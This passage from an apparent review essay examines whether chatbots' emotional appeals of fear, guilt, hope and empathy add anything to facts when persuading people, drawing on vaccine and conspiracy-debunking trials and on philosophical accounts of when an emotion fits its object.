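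Dropouts make the chatbots' early results a little less certain. About 19% of the parents assigned to a chatbot never answered the main question, compared with about 10% of those who read nothing. The parents who dropped out were also slightly more hesitant to begin with. Sehgal and colleagues estimated the missing answers statistically, and their main result held up when they used other methods.

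The trial didn't vary emotion, but some of its results bear on empathy. Parents rated the chatbot in its usual style as more empathetic than the government information, but it persuaded them no better. In an exploratory analysis, parents whose conversations contained more personal, empathic exchanges ended up less willing to vaccinate. Sehgal and colleagues advise caution here, and the result doesn't show that empathy put parents off, because a parent who talks about her fears will probably get more sympathy from a chatbot and also be harder to persuade. The conversational chatbot's weaker result isn't evidence against a friendly tone either, because that chatbot gave parents fewer than half as many words as the other one (about 370 against 820).

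A chatbot told to persuade may not use much emotion. The same team coded chatbot conversations about bowel cancer screening in *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025). On average, 65% of the chatbot's turns taught the person something, 22% checked how the person felt, and about 1% prompted a change of perspective. About half included a normalizing statement, which tells people that their reaction is common. Researchers who compare a chatbot like this with a leaflet are mostly comparing two ways of giving information.

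Other trials have had more encouraging results. In an American trial described by Sehgal and colleagues, a chatbot running on GPT-4 raised parents' intentions more than a CDC brochure did. However, parents spent much longer with the chatbot than with the brochure, and they reported their intentions in the same session. In a Chinese trial, parents who could consult a chatbot for two weeks were much more likely to book or obtain an HPV vaccination for their children than parents who had no such help. This trial measured behaviour, which is rare in this field. But because it compared the chatbot with no chatbot, it can't show whether warmth, facts or a timely reminder made the difference.

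In *A comparison of the persuasiveness of human and ChatGPT generated pro-vaccine messages*, Xia, Song and Zhu (2025) asked 60 students in China to rate short HPV vaccine messages written by GPT-4 and by people on 17 topics. GPT-4's messages scored higher on four topics, including side effects and misconceptions about the vaccine. The human messages scored higher on one, the convenience of getting vaccinated, but with 17 comparisons that difference could easily be chance. The other 12 topics showed no significant difference.

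None of the topics was an emotion, and the students only said how persuasive they found each message, so the study can't show that GPT-4 is better at emotional appeals or that its messages get anyone vaccinated. A more relevant side result is that on three topics that call for objectivity, such as scientific explanation and giving both sides, the students preferred baseline messages to those that either GPT-4 or people had written to persuade. Xia and colleagues suspect that an obvious wish to persuade lowered trust. An emotional appeal could have the same problem if the reader notices that it is meant to persuade.

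### Behaviour over several weeks

Most of the experiments so far ended within about an hour of the message. Health coaching lasts longer, and researchers can sometimes record what people do instead of asking them. *Bloom* (2025) describes a four-week trial in which 54 people used an exercise app with or without a language-model coach. People with the coach spent more than five times as long in the app and came to believe more strongly that exercise was doing them good, but data from their wearable devices didn't clearly show that they moved more than the others. The trial was small, and because it compared having a coach with not having one, it can't show what an encouraging tone adds.

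A friendlier manner may have changed behaviour in one case. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a three-week study in which Kumar and colleagues found that a sociable language-model agent led people to start and complete more daily mindfulness exercises. The study measured behaviour, which is better evidence than a stated intention. But a chatbot can be sociable without appealing to fear, guilt, hope or empathy.

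*The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* pools nine measures of health behaviour from six trials of several kinds of chatbot in adolescents and young adults, and finds a small average effect of 0.11 standard deviations. That is the effect of a whole chatbot programme, so the part due to its emotional style is probably smaller, and a trial would need thousands of participants to detect it.

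Some recent studies make stronger claims for empathy than their methods allow. In *Digital twin–supported behavioral intention in mothers of young children*, mothers used a system that combined empathic replies about preventing childhood obesity with a "digital twin", a simulation of the child's future. After one session, they rated their intention to act at 4.93 out of 5 on average. Scores so close to the maximum can't show what the empathy contributed. *Florence Chatbot Evaluations, WHO Dialogic Commitment, and Vaccination Intention* (Lan, Zhu and Cheng, 2026) found that people who felt more emotional connection with the World Health Organization's chatbot also saw the organisation as more committed to dialogue, and that this perception was associated with a stronger intention to get vaccinated. But the study didn't vary the chatbot's style, and people who already favour vaccines may simply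 like a chatbot that recommends them.

### Guilt and other gaps

Guilt is the least tested of the four emotions. We found no trial in which a chatbot used it to encourage a healthy action. The only clear health test of hope is Wang and Peng's sunscreen experiment. That experiment also tested fear, as did the smoking messages of Chang and colleagues, which were not conversations. Researchers have studied empathy the most, but always in combination with something else, such as respect for autonomy or a whole counselling method. We also found no trial that isolated one of these emotions in a chatbot's advice on alcohol, exercise or medication.

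The closest evidence on guilt comes from requests for charitable donations. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) used language models to label the persuader's tactics in 1,017 conversations, probably between pairs of people. Of the 104 conversations in which the persuader used guilt, 32.7% ended in a donation, compared with 56.0% of the rest. Guilt was the only tactic associated with significantly fewer donations, even after adjusting for how interested and positive the other person seemed. This fits O'Keefe's finding that explicit guilt appeals persuade less. But persuaders may turn to guilt when they are already failing to persuade, and the adjustment can't fully rule out that explanation.

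An experiment can avoid this problem by deciding in advance who hears which appeal. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes such an experiment outside health. The researchers gave language models shared instructions plus one of eight randomly assigned persuasive strategies, and recorded whether people signed a petition. In one strategy, anticipated regret, the model led people to imagine how they would feel if they failed to act. Reply C, the guilt appeal to the parent, does much the same. A vaccine trial could use this design and record booked appointments instead of signatures, provided that every version of the chatbot gave parents the same facts.

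## Does emotion add anything to facts when a chatbot corrects a false belief?

The vaccine and exercise chatbots were meant to encourage an action. Other chatbots only try to correct a false belief, and researchers studying these have done more to separate the effect of facts from the effect of emotion, by removing the friendliness from some conversations and the facts from others. Most of this work concerns conspiracy theories, which are a hard test for facts because many psychologists think people believe them partly for emotional reasons.

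### The debunking experiment

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo summarised each theory in a short statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then had a three-round conversation with the model, which took about eight minutes. The model argued against the theory and answered their evidence with some participants, and discussed an unrelated topic with the rest.

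In two experiments with 2,190 believers, the debunking conversations reduced belief by about 20%. Confidence fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27% of the people whose theory the model had challenged finished below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The researchers asked those participants again after ten days and two months, and found no sign that belief had risen again.

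Costello and colleagues suggest that many believers in conspiracy theories do change their minds when someone answers the specific evidence they rely on, and that earlier corrections were too general. This is a problem for the idea that people adopt these theories to meet psychological needs, such as a sense of control or of being special, because facts should barely affect what people believe if they want to believe it.

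Several researchers think this goes too far. The psychologist Robbie Sutton, quoted in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, compares a conspiracy theory to junk food: "You eat it, but you're still hungry." The need that led to the belief is still there, and most participants went on believing. Sutton also told Semafor that the argument confuses the cure with the cause. In Nautilus, the cognitive scientist Kerem Oktar says he wouldn't expect information alone to have a large effect on a belief that ties someone to a family or a political group.

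Among people who rated their theory as extremely important to them, the conversation reduced belief by only 5.8 points more than the control conversation did, which fits these objections. But that is still a reduction, and the result doesn't show that a message aimed at the underlying need would have done better.

The experiment couldn't test whether emotion adds anything to facts, because it didn't vary emotion. The researchers told the model to persuade people "very effectively" and let it choose how. In Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024), Rand says the chatbot was very polite and did "a lot of rapport building". Wardle, Brown and Scales read the transcripts and report in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (2026) that the chatbot often used open questions, affirmations and reflective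 listening, all standard techniques of motivational interviewing, without being told to.

Participants got warmth and evidence together. One participant believed that aliens had appeared at a shopping mall in Miami. The chatbot said it appreciated their perspective, then explained why so many police might turn up for a fight among teenagers. The participant's belief fell from 78 to 12, but we can't tell from the conversation alone how much of that drop was due to the explanation.

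### Removing the warmth and removing the facts

The same three researchers tried to find out in *Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025). They ran an experiment with 1,297 participants and eight versions of the debunking conversation, each meant to rule out a possible explanation of the original result. These were among the changes:

| What the researchers changed | Did belief fall? |
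|---|---|
| They told participants that the AI aimed to change their minds | Yes |
| They asked participants to debate the AI | Yes |
| The AI gave factual information without otherwise trying to persuade | Yes |
| The AI wrote much shorter messages | Yes |
| The AI tried to persuade without giving any counterevidence | No |

Of the eight versions, only the one without counterevidence failed. The version that simply gave information comes closest to removing the warmth. Rand also told Nieman Lab about a follow-up, then unpublished, in which the researchers told the chatbot to stop building rapport and just present the facts. He said it worked "just as well", but gave no figures.

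*Just the facts* also analyzes the tactics that GPT-4 used, and only the reasoning-based ones significantly helped explain the change in belief. In posts about the study, Costello (2025) adds that emotional appeals and rhetorical flourishes "mattered less". Participants who felt persuaded mostly credited the AI's rational, evidence-based approach.

The analysis of tactics is weaker evidence than the comparison between versions. The researchers assigned people to versions at random, but the model chose its tactics during the conversation, partly in response to what each person wrote. As in the HPV vaccine trial, it may have expressed more sympathy to people who were harder to persuade. People's own explanations are also doubtful, since it is more flattering to say that evidence changed your mind than that a chatbot's kindness did.

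The version without counterevidence failed, which is good evidence that warmth and rhetoric alone can't correct a false belief, at least in a short conversation about a conspiracy theory. With about 160 people per version on average, the experiment could have missed a small effect. It was also unfair to emotional appeals in one respect. A chatbot that can't mention any evidence can't tell people what there is to be afraid of or relieved about, so it can't easily evoke a fitting emotion.

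A correction may also draw on more than facts. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, when little was known. A five-turn conversation reduced belief in conspiracy theories about the shooting by 0.38 standard deviations among 789 American adults. According to Costello, the model couldn't refute the theories with facts, so it encouraged caution and critical thinking. Some facts were available, and part of the comparison group read a sheet of them, but the result suggests that a good reason to suspend judgement can work even without a full refutation.

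### Friendliness, condescension and the label on the speaker

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. Within each group, GPT-4o either wrote in a neutral style or imitated a human conversation partner. About half the participants discussed a conspiracy theory, and the rest discussed another kind of belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim.

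Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference, and a further statistical test gave strong evidence that neither mattered. The deception only partly worked. Of the participants who talked to the "expert", 45% later described it in human terms and 21% suspected it was an AI. Excluding the suspicious participants didn't change the result.

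Boissin and colleagues conclude that the persuasion comes from the facts. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because the chatbot argued from facts in every version. A humanlike style also isn't the same as an emotional appeal.

Experiments that vary a chatbot's tone come closer to answering this question. In an interview for Ward's *How AI Talks People Out of Conspiracy Theories* (2026), Rand described new experiments comparing affirming, neutral and condescending chatbots. The affirming chatbot was no more effective than the neutral one. The condescending one was somewhat less effective, but only when people knew it was an AI. When people thought they were talking to an expert, condescension didn't make it less effective, though it made them less interested in talking to the expert. Rand and his colleagues hadn't written up these experiments when he gave the interview, so nobody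 outside the team could check the numbers.

If the results hold up, they apply to Reply E, which tells our parent "I would be worried too" before giving her the facts. Leaving that sentence out would probably not make her less likely to believe the facts, but it might affect whether she asks another question. A parent at home can close the chat at any time, whereas participants in an experiment have agreed to finish the conversation.

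*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment, gives a reason not to generalise too quickly from conspiracy theories to health. People discussed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot labelled either as an AI or as a human, such as a journalist or a student, with the same instructions in both cases. Compared with a control group, confidence in the theory fell by 7.9 points with the AI label and by 13.8 points with the human label.

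Participants found their partner less neutral and more threatening to their freedom to choose when it was labeled an AI. Perceived neutrality explained the difference in persuasion, but the sense of threat, which can lead to reactance, didn't clearly explain it. Ballot and colleagues left out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. Those people may have been harder to persuade, although their initial beliefs were similar to everyone else's.

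Ballot and colleagues suggest that the source matters more when the topic is personal, and that people may have become warier of chatbots since the earlier experiment. In either case, much the same arguments can have quite different effects depending on the listener's attitude to the speaker. This isn't evidence that the chatbot should add emotional language, because it didn't do so under any of the three human labels.

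An older experiment without chatbots compared evidence with two other approaches more directly. Orosz, Krekó and colleagues (2016), in *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing*, found that rational arguments and ridicule of believers both reduced conspiracy beliefs among 813 Hungarians, while asking people to empathise with the targets of the theories had no effect. The experiment tested empathy for a third party rather than sympathy with the believer, so it is weak evidence about Reply E. The success of ridicule, however, counts against the idea that only evidence can weaken a conspiracy belief.

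### Facts and stories in political persuasion

Two large studies of political persuasion also favour evidence. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues told language models to use different strategies. Models that focused on giving information changed people's attitudes more than those that told stories, recast the issue in moral terms or used deep canvassing, a long, empathic style of conversation. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues found that models arguing for election candidates relied mainly on facts and evidence rather than sophisticated psychological techniques.

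In both studies, some of the "facts" were false. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A large amount of specific, relevant material that looks like evidence may therefore be what persuades people, and a chatbot can also use such material to promote a conspiracy theory.

Empathy can still work in political conversations. Costello reports a study in which an AI used deep canvassing to talk with people about undocumented immigrants. Prejudice fell by 0.13 standard deviations compared with a control group, and 30–40% of the changes in attitude remained five weeks later. That comparison doesn't show that an empathic conversation works better than a factual one. Prejudice is also partly a feeling, so it may respond more to empathy than a belief about who shot President Kennedy does.

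### Four kinds of argument over eighteen weeks

Few researchers have told a chatbot to make an explicitly emotional argument and then followed people for months. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, describes one such experiment, in which GPT-3.5 tried to persuade Americans that people should be allowed to buy and sell kidneys. Sheen randomly assigned 632 participants to one of four kinds of argument or to a control group that wrote a paragraph about their own view. The four kinds were utilitarian arguments, which appealed to the overall good; deontological arguments, which appealed to rights and duties; emotional appeals; and stories.

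Participants rated their attitude on a nine-point scale before the conversation and four times afterwards. The table shows the change from the first rating in standard deviations.

| Argument | Straight after | 1 week | 7 weeks | 18 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Deontological | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Emotional | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Narrative | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
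| Control | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

(The thesis doesn't state the first narrative figure, but it follows from the test result that Sheen reports.)

All four kinds of argument changed attitudes at first. After one week, the change was no longer statistically significant for emotional arguments, and after seven weeks it was significant only for stories. But at seven weeks the effects of emotional arguments and stories were almost the same (0.18 and 0.22), and tests found no significant differences between the groups' changes from the first week onwards. The results therefore don't show that stories have a longer-lasting effect than emotional arguments.

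There is also little evidence that any of the arguments had a lasting effect. As a group, the people who talked to the chatbot were still slightly more favourable after eighteen weeks than at the start. But their change was no longer significantly larger than the control group's at seven or eighteen weeks, and only 350 of the 632 participants remained at the end.

Sheen's sample replies show how hard the categories are to separate. The emotional reply includes an appeal to imagine "being trapped in a cycle of suffering", but also the argument that a legal market would get kidneys to patients sooner. The narrative reply is about Leila, a young villager with kidney failure, whose possible donor leaves because the law forbids her to pay him. That story is at least as sad as the emotional reply. Even the utilitarian reply mentions patients dying on waiting lists. The experiment therefore compares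 messages that all combine feeling with reasons but differ in emphasis.

The topic limits what we can infer about false beliefs, because whether people should be allowed to sell kidneys is partly a question of values, and someone can oppose it without making a factual mistake. This may be why arguments with few hard facts changed attitudes here, while the debunking chatbot failed without counterevidence. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, and Sheen limited its messages to 100 words. A current model might write a much more moving appeal or a much better argument.

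### The people who resisted

Most experiments on these conversations measure belief before and after, then compare averages. Wardle and colleagues object to this approach. They looked instead at how people in the debunking transcripts reacted to the chatbot, especially those it didn't convince.

Some of these people were angry. "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses," one wrote. Others treated the chatbot as a naive person. "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker," another told it. This participant took the chatbot's hopeful tone as a reason to dismiss its arguments. Wardle and colleagues call this negative anthropomorphism, giving a machine unflattering human qualities, such as gullibility, and then holding them against it.

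They argue that before-and-after surveys can't detect such reactions, and that some resisters may have left with stronger beliefs. They also point out that researchers don't fully know what they tested, because one paragraph of instructions produced 1.4 million words of chatbot text, and small changes to the instructions can considerably alter the style of persuasion. This matters for any claim about emotion because telling a chatbot to be factual or emotional doesn't guarantee that it will be.

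The transcripts can't show that anger or distrust caused people to resist, because a person may decide to reject an argument first and insult the speaker afterwards. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* does provide some experimental evidence that distrust matters. The group that got the strongest treatment rated the model as less persuasive and was less willing to repeat the exercise.

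Widespread backfiring seems unlikely. Costello and colleagues estimated the effect for people with different combinations of characteristics, and belief fell in every subgroup, by 6.6 to 20.5 points. Individuals within a subgroup could still have become more convinced. Wardle and colleagues don't claim that emotional appeals would have persuaded the resisters, and the remark about sunshine and rainbows suggests that more cheerfulness could have made things worse.

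### Is emotion idle if facts are enough?

The experiments are fairly strong evidence that a chatbot can correct many false beliefs without trying to be warm, but we would need more evidence to conclude that emotion contributes nothing.

To test whether emotion adds anything to facts, researchers would need to compare a factual conversation with one that adds a strong emotional appeal to the same facts. *Just the facts* mostly tests the effect of removing elements from the chatbot's responses. Removing the chatbot's usual politeness makes little difference, but that politeness may not have been much of an emotional appeal. Rand's comparison of affirming and neutral chatbots is closer to the test needed, and it found no benefit from affirmation. But affirmation is a mild form of empathy, and the experiment didn't test fear, guilt or hope.

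Chatbots may also make weak emotional appeals unless researchers work hard on the instructions. For example, the chatbot that discussed bowel cancer screening mostly gave information. Sheen did ask for emotional arguments, and asked participants whether the chatbot had used emotion. But participants weren't asked what they had felt, so the experiment may have tested emotional wording rather than emotion.

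Emotional appeals could also have benefits that average effects on belief don't capture, such as the greater trust that Holford and colleagues found in their simulated consultations. Trust may matter little in a single eight-minute conversation but much more when someone is deciding whether to come back. These experiments could have missed a small or moderate benefit, but that doesn't show that emotional appeals work, and a designer who wants to correct a false belief should still start with accurate, specific evidence.

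The hardest problem is that a factual message can stir emotion without any emotional wording. In Ward's interview, Rand gives the example of people who think the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job because jet fuel can't melt steel. The correction is that steel loses about half its strength at 1,100 degrees, so the beams didn't have to melt. Nothing in that wording is emotional, yet it might be a great relief to someone who had believed that the government murdered thousands of its own citizens. Similarly, the figures in Reply A could frighten our parent just as much without "Please don't wait".

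Removing emotional language from a chatbot therefore doesn't remove emotion from the conversation. Suppose the parent reads that serious side effects are rare, feels relieved and stops believing that the vaccine is dangerous. Her relief may simply result from her new belief, or it may have helped her take the evidence seriously by making the subject less frightening to think about. The debunking experiments can't distinguish these cases, because they measured how confident people were before and after, and that would be the same in both.

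## Can an emotion be a response to reasons?

A parent who feels relieved when she reads that a vaccine's serious side effects are rare has reacted sensibly, because she has learned that the vaccine is safer than she feared. We would be puzzled if she felt jealous instead. On the reason-tracking view, this is because what she read gives her a reason to feel relieved but no reason to feel jealous. Philosophers who hold this view disagree about what emotions are but agree that an emotion can be right or wrong about its object.

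### Aristotle on fear and judgement

In the *Rhetoric*, his fourth-century BC treatise on persuasion, Aristotle defines emotions as feelings, accompanied by pain or pleasure, that change people in ways that affect their judgements. He says speakers can persuade by putting the audience in a certain frame of mind, as well as through their own character and their argument. To evoke an emotion, a speaker has to know what state of mind people are in when they feel it, whom they feel it towards and on what grounds. To make people angry, for instance, a speaker has to present someone as having slighted them, and the audience can ask whether that is true.

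Aristotle defines fear as pain or disturbance at the thought of a destructive or painful evil to come. The evil has to seem close. He says that everyone knows they will die, but people don't worry about it while death seems far off. There also has to be some hope of escape, because fear makes people deliberate and nobody deliberates about a hopeless situation. Witte's model contains much the same idea, that a frightened person deals with the danger only if she thinks she can avert it.

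Aristotle also criticises emotional appeals at the start of the *Rhetoric*. He complains that earlier writers taught speakers to rouse a jury to anger, envy or pity, and compares this to bending a carpenter's rule before using it. Scholars disagree about how this fits with the rest of the book. On one reading, he objects only to emotions that have nothing to do with the case. A juror's pity for the defendant's children may be reasonable, but it has no bearing on whether the defendant stole the money.

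### Judgements, perceptions and attitudes

In *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), Martha Nussbaum defends a strong version of the view when she argues that emotions are judgements of value. By judgement she means accepting that things are as they appear. A mother who fears for her child accepts that something bad may happen, that it would be seriously bad, and that she can't fully control it. Nussbaum's main example is her grief at her own mother's death, which she says consisted in accepting that someone irreplaceable was gone. If she is right, a speaker who frightens someone with true facts changes that person's mind about what is at stake, as an argument would.

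Other philosophers think this makes emotions too much like beliefs, and compare them to perceptions instead. In *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), Ronald de Sousa stresses their effect on attention. There are always more facts than anyone can consider, and an emotion makes some of them stand out and suggests which questions to pursue. Christine Tappolet takes the comparison further in *Emotions, Values, and Agency* (2016). She thinks fearing a dog is having a perceptual experience of it as fearsome, much as someone might see it as brown. Like a perception, the fear can be accurate or mistaken, and it can be mistaken without any bad reasoning.

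Deonna and Teroni argue in *The Emotions* that the evaluation in an emotion lies in the attitude a person takes. Believing and doubting that it will rain are different attitudes to the same thing. Fear of a dog is likewise an attitude towards the dog, felt in the body as a readiness to protect oneself, and it is correct only if the dog is dangerous. A person has to see, remember or believe something about the dog before she can fear it, so her fear is only as well grounded as that information. On this account, a parent's fear of measles can't be better grounded than the figures she got from the chatbot.

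Attitudinal theories have also led to a more personal account of when emotions are correct. Pål-Wallin argues in *Affective Engagement* that emotions express what a person cares about, so whether an emotion suits a situation depends on that person's concerns and commitments. This explains why a mother may reasonably fear more for her own child than for a stranger's. It also means that a chatbot can't fully judge whether someone's fear is appropriate without knowing what matters to her, although facts such as how often measles puts children in hospital don't depend on what she cares about.

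### When an emotion fits

An emotion is fitting when its object has the feature that the emotion presents it as having. Fear fits what is dangerous, guilt fits one's own wrongdoing, and hope fits a good outcome that is possible but not certain. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson gave the standard account in *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000). As Vida Yao explains, they warned philosophers not to confuse whether an emotion is morally proper with whether it represents its object accurately. The moralistic fallacy is to infer that an emotion doesn't fit because it would be wrong to feel it. Yao also questions how far this distinction applies.

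A racist joke is the usual example. According to a review of D'Arms and Jacobson's later book *Rational Sentimentalism*, they think such a joke can be funny, which is a reason to be amused, even though there are moral reasons not to be. Even a virtuous person's reactions are an unreliable guide to which emotions fit a situation, because a brave person won't fear everything that is fearsome.

An emotion can also be useful without fitting. Hooker (2024), in *Fittingness and Well-Being*, discusses a familiar example in which an evil demon will torture us unless we admire him. Admiring him would spare us the torture, but it wouldn't make him admirable. Similarly, if a chatbot exaggerates the death rate from measles and a parent vaccinates her child in alarm, her alarm is useful, but measles is not as deadly as the chatbot leads her to think.

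Fit is also a matter of degree. D'Arms and Jacobson distinguish an emotion's "shape" from its "size". Fear of a harmless spider has the wrong shape because the spider isn't dangerous. Terror at a wasp has the right shape, since wasps sting, but for most people it is too large.

### Three conditions for giving reasons through feeling

If emotions can fit or fail to fit, we can work out what an emotional appeal needs in order to give someone a reason:

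1. **Truth:** the claim that evokes the feeling is true.
2. **Relevance:** the feeling is about the matter the person is deciding.
3. **Proportion:** the strength of the feeling matches the stakes.

The truth condition follows from the idea of fit, because a false claim about danger gives people no reason to be afraid. Someone frightened by the claim might still be in danger from something else, but only by coincidence.

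The question of relevance comes from Aristotle's complaint about juries. A feeling can fit its object and still have nothing to do with the decision. Suppose a chatbot tells our parent that it will be sad if she puts off the vaccine. Even if the chatbot could be sad and she pitied it, her pity would have nothing to do with measles. The guilt appeal about infecting a baby is more relevant, because her decision affects other people's babies. It is less clear whether the guilt fits, since she would have to be at fault for waiting, and that depends partly on how likely she should have thought the harm was.

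An empathic appeal can also meet or fail these conditions. "I would be worried too" implies that worry is reasonable, but a parent considering postponing a vaccine may be worried about the vaccine rather than the disease. If she fears that the vaccine causes autism, agreeing with her worry endorses a fear that doesn't fit the facts. A chatbot can avoid this by saying what it would be worried about.

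The proportion condition comes from D'Arms and Jacobson's point about the size of an emotion. It is the hardest condition to apply because a message can fail it without containing anything false.

### How much fear does "one in five" support?

The hospital figure in the accurate warning applies only to a child who already has measles. To decide whether to delay the vaccine, our parent also needs to know how likely her child is to catch it:

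**Risk of hospitalisation = chance of infection × chance of hospitalisation if infected**

The table uses the same "one in five" figure for two children.

| Child | Chance of infection | Chance of hospitalisation if infected | Risk of hospitalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unvaccinated, with an invented 1% chance of catching measles during the delay | 1% | 20% | 0.2%, or 1 in 500 |
| Unvaccinated and in close contact with a measles patient during an outbreak | Up to 90% | 20% | Up to 18%, or more than 1 in 6 |

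The 1% is only an illustration, and is probably much too high for a family far from any outbreak, given how few of the country's millions of unvaccinated people caught measles this year. The 90% is from the CDC's estimate that up to nine in ten unprotected people close to a measles patient will catch the disease. With this year's hospital rate of 17% for under-fives, the two children's risks would be 0.17% and about 15% instead. Either way, the second child's risk is up to 90 times the first child's.

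Great alarm is proportionate for the parent of the exposed child. She should phone a doctor at once, partly because a dose of MMR within 72 hours of exposure can still prevent the disease. If the first parent felt equally alarmed, her fear would be excessive, even though she had read the same true statistic. She could easily make this mistake by misreading "about one in five unvaccinated people who catch it" as "about one in five unvaccinated people".

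No formula converts a risk of 0.2% into a correct amount of fear, and a child's death is serious enough to justify some worry even when it is very unlikely. The proportion condition can only rule out clear mismatches, such as equal dread in these two cases.

Mild worry can still support a firm recommendation. If one dose cuts the chance of infection by 93%, the first child's risk of hospitalisation falls from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 7,000. That reduction is worth one appointment and a small risk of serious side effects. A chatbot can therefore mention the low chance of infection without weakening the case for vaccinating. It may be less persuasive, however, since Tannenbaum and colleagues found that stressing a threat's likelihood helps.

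### Do emotions supply reasons or call for them?

Michael Brady accepts that emotions help people understand what matters, but denies that they supply reasons for beliefs about value. In *Emotional Insight* (2013), he argues that emotions call for such reasons instead. A woman frightened by a noise downstairs at night doesn't normally treat her fear as settling whether she is in danger. She listens for more sounds and tries to work out whether anyone is there. By contrast, someone who sees a red cup in good light has no need to look for further reasons to think it is red. For Brady, the woman's fear keeps her attention on the noise until she finds out whether there is any danger.

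Müller (2021) discusses a related view, on which to fear something is to fear it *as* a danger, but the idea that it is dangerous comes from a separate mental state. On this view, a parent must take measles to be dangerous before she can fear it, so her fear can't inform her of the danger.

A defender of the reason-tracking view can accept much of this. In an accurate warning, the figures are the reasons, and fear helps the parent notice them and give them weight. De Sousa's point about attention is compatible with Brady's argument and may even fit it well. Conversation also suits the role Brady gives fear, because a frightened parent can ask a chatbot how likely her child is to catch measles.

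An experienced nurse may feel uneasy about a patient before she can say what is wrong, and if her unease has often proved correct, it is some evidence in its own right. This doesn't help the case for emotional appeals much, because a fear that a chatbot has just evoked has no such record and depends on whatever the chatbot wrote. If the chatbot gave no facts, Brady is right that the parent has no new reason to believe anything, though she may have a motive to find out more.

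### Fears that survive contrary beliefs

Many people are afraid of flying although they believe it is safe. Philosophers call such emotions recalcitrant. They are awkward for Nussbaum's view that emotions are judgments, because a frightened passenger would have to judge both that the plane is dangerous and that it isn't. Nussbaum replies that people often hold contradictory beliefs, especially when one of them dates from childhood.

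Perceptual theorists have an easier answer. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who has measured them, so it isn't surprising that a fear can persist in the same way. However, the philosopher Bennett Helm has argued that we criticise the passenger's fear as irrational but don't criticise anyone for seeing the illusion. This suggests that we expect emotions, unlike eyesight, to respond to reasons.

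Emotions also change when the reasons for them haven't. *The Rationality of Emotions Across Time* considers how quickly people return to their normal mood after a loved one dies. The loss is as great as before, so the paper concludes that this recovery is neither fitting nor a response to reasons, and looks for an explanation in the nature of emotions.

These cases show that emotions respond to reasons imperfectly, and so do beliefs. Most participants in the debunking experiments still believed their conspiracy theory after reading good evidence against it. Stubborn fears are therefore no more proof that emotional appeals bypass reason than stubborn beliefs are proof that arguments do.

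False emotional appeals are harder to excuse because an emotion can outlast the belief that caused it. If a chatbot exaggerates a disease's death rate to a parent and corrects itself a minute later, the parent may believe the correction but stay frightened. Fear of a vaccine may linger too, which may be one reason Nyhan and colleagues' correction of the claim that vaccines cause autism made some parents less willing to vaccinate.

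### Feelings that ignore numbers

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, has collected much evidence that people's feelings respond poorly to numbers. If he is right, few emotional appeals will meet the proportion condition, even if they are accurate.

Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee give one of the clearest examples in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median answer was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. When the threat was a painful electric shock, the median answers were $7 and $10. People responded mainly to the possibility of a shock and little to how likely it was. Our two families differ in almost the same way, since one child has a 1% chance of infection and the other has a chance of up to 90%.

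The way a speaker expresses a number also matters. In an experiment by Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor (2000), clinicians had to decide whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. 21% refused when they read that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing a violent act, compared with 41% when they read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit one. Slovic thinks "20 out of every 100" makes people picture violent patients. Similarly, "one in five" could make a parent picture a child in hospital.

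This objection is stronger than those based on Brady's argument or recalcitrant fears, because it applies to honest speakers with correct figures. It doesn't show that proportionate feeling is impossible, since people did pay somewhat more to avoid a near-certain shock. A chatbot can help by giving the chance of infection first, or by comparing the result with a risk the parent already knows. But a speaker who knows that one wording is much more frightening than another can't defend the choice just by pointing out that both are true.

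### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Two of the largest chatbot developers publish documents that describe how they want their models to influence people. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, comes close to the reason-tracking view. Anthropic allows its chatbot, Claude, to change people's beliefs and actions by appealing to emotions "in ways that are accurate and relevant", and lists this alongside sharing evidence and giving good arguments. It describes manipulation as influence by illegitimate means that bypass a person's "rational agency". Anthropic therefore doesn't think that every emotional appeal bypasses reason.

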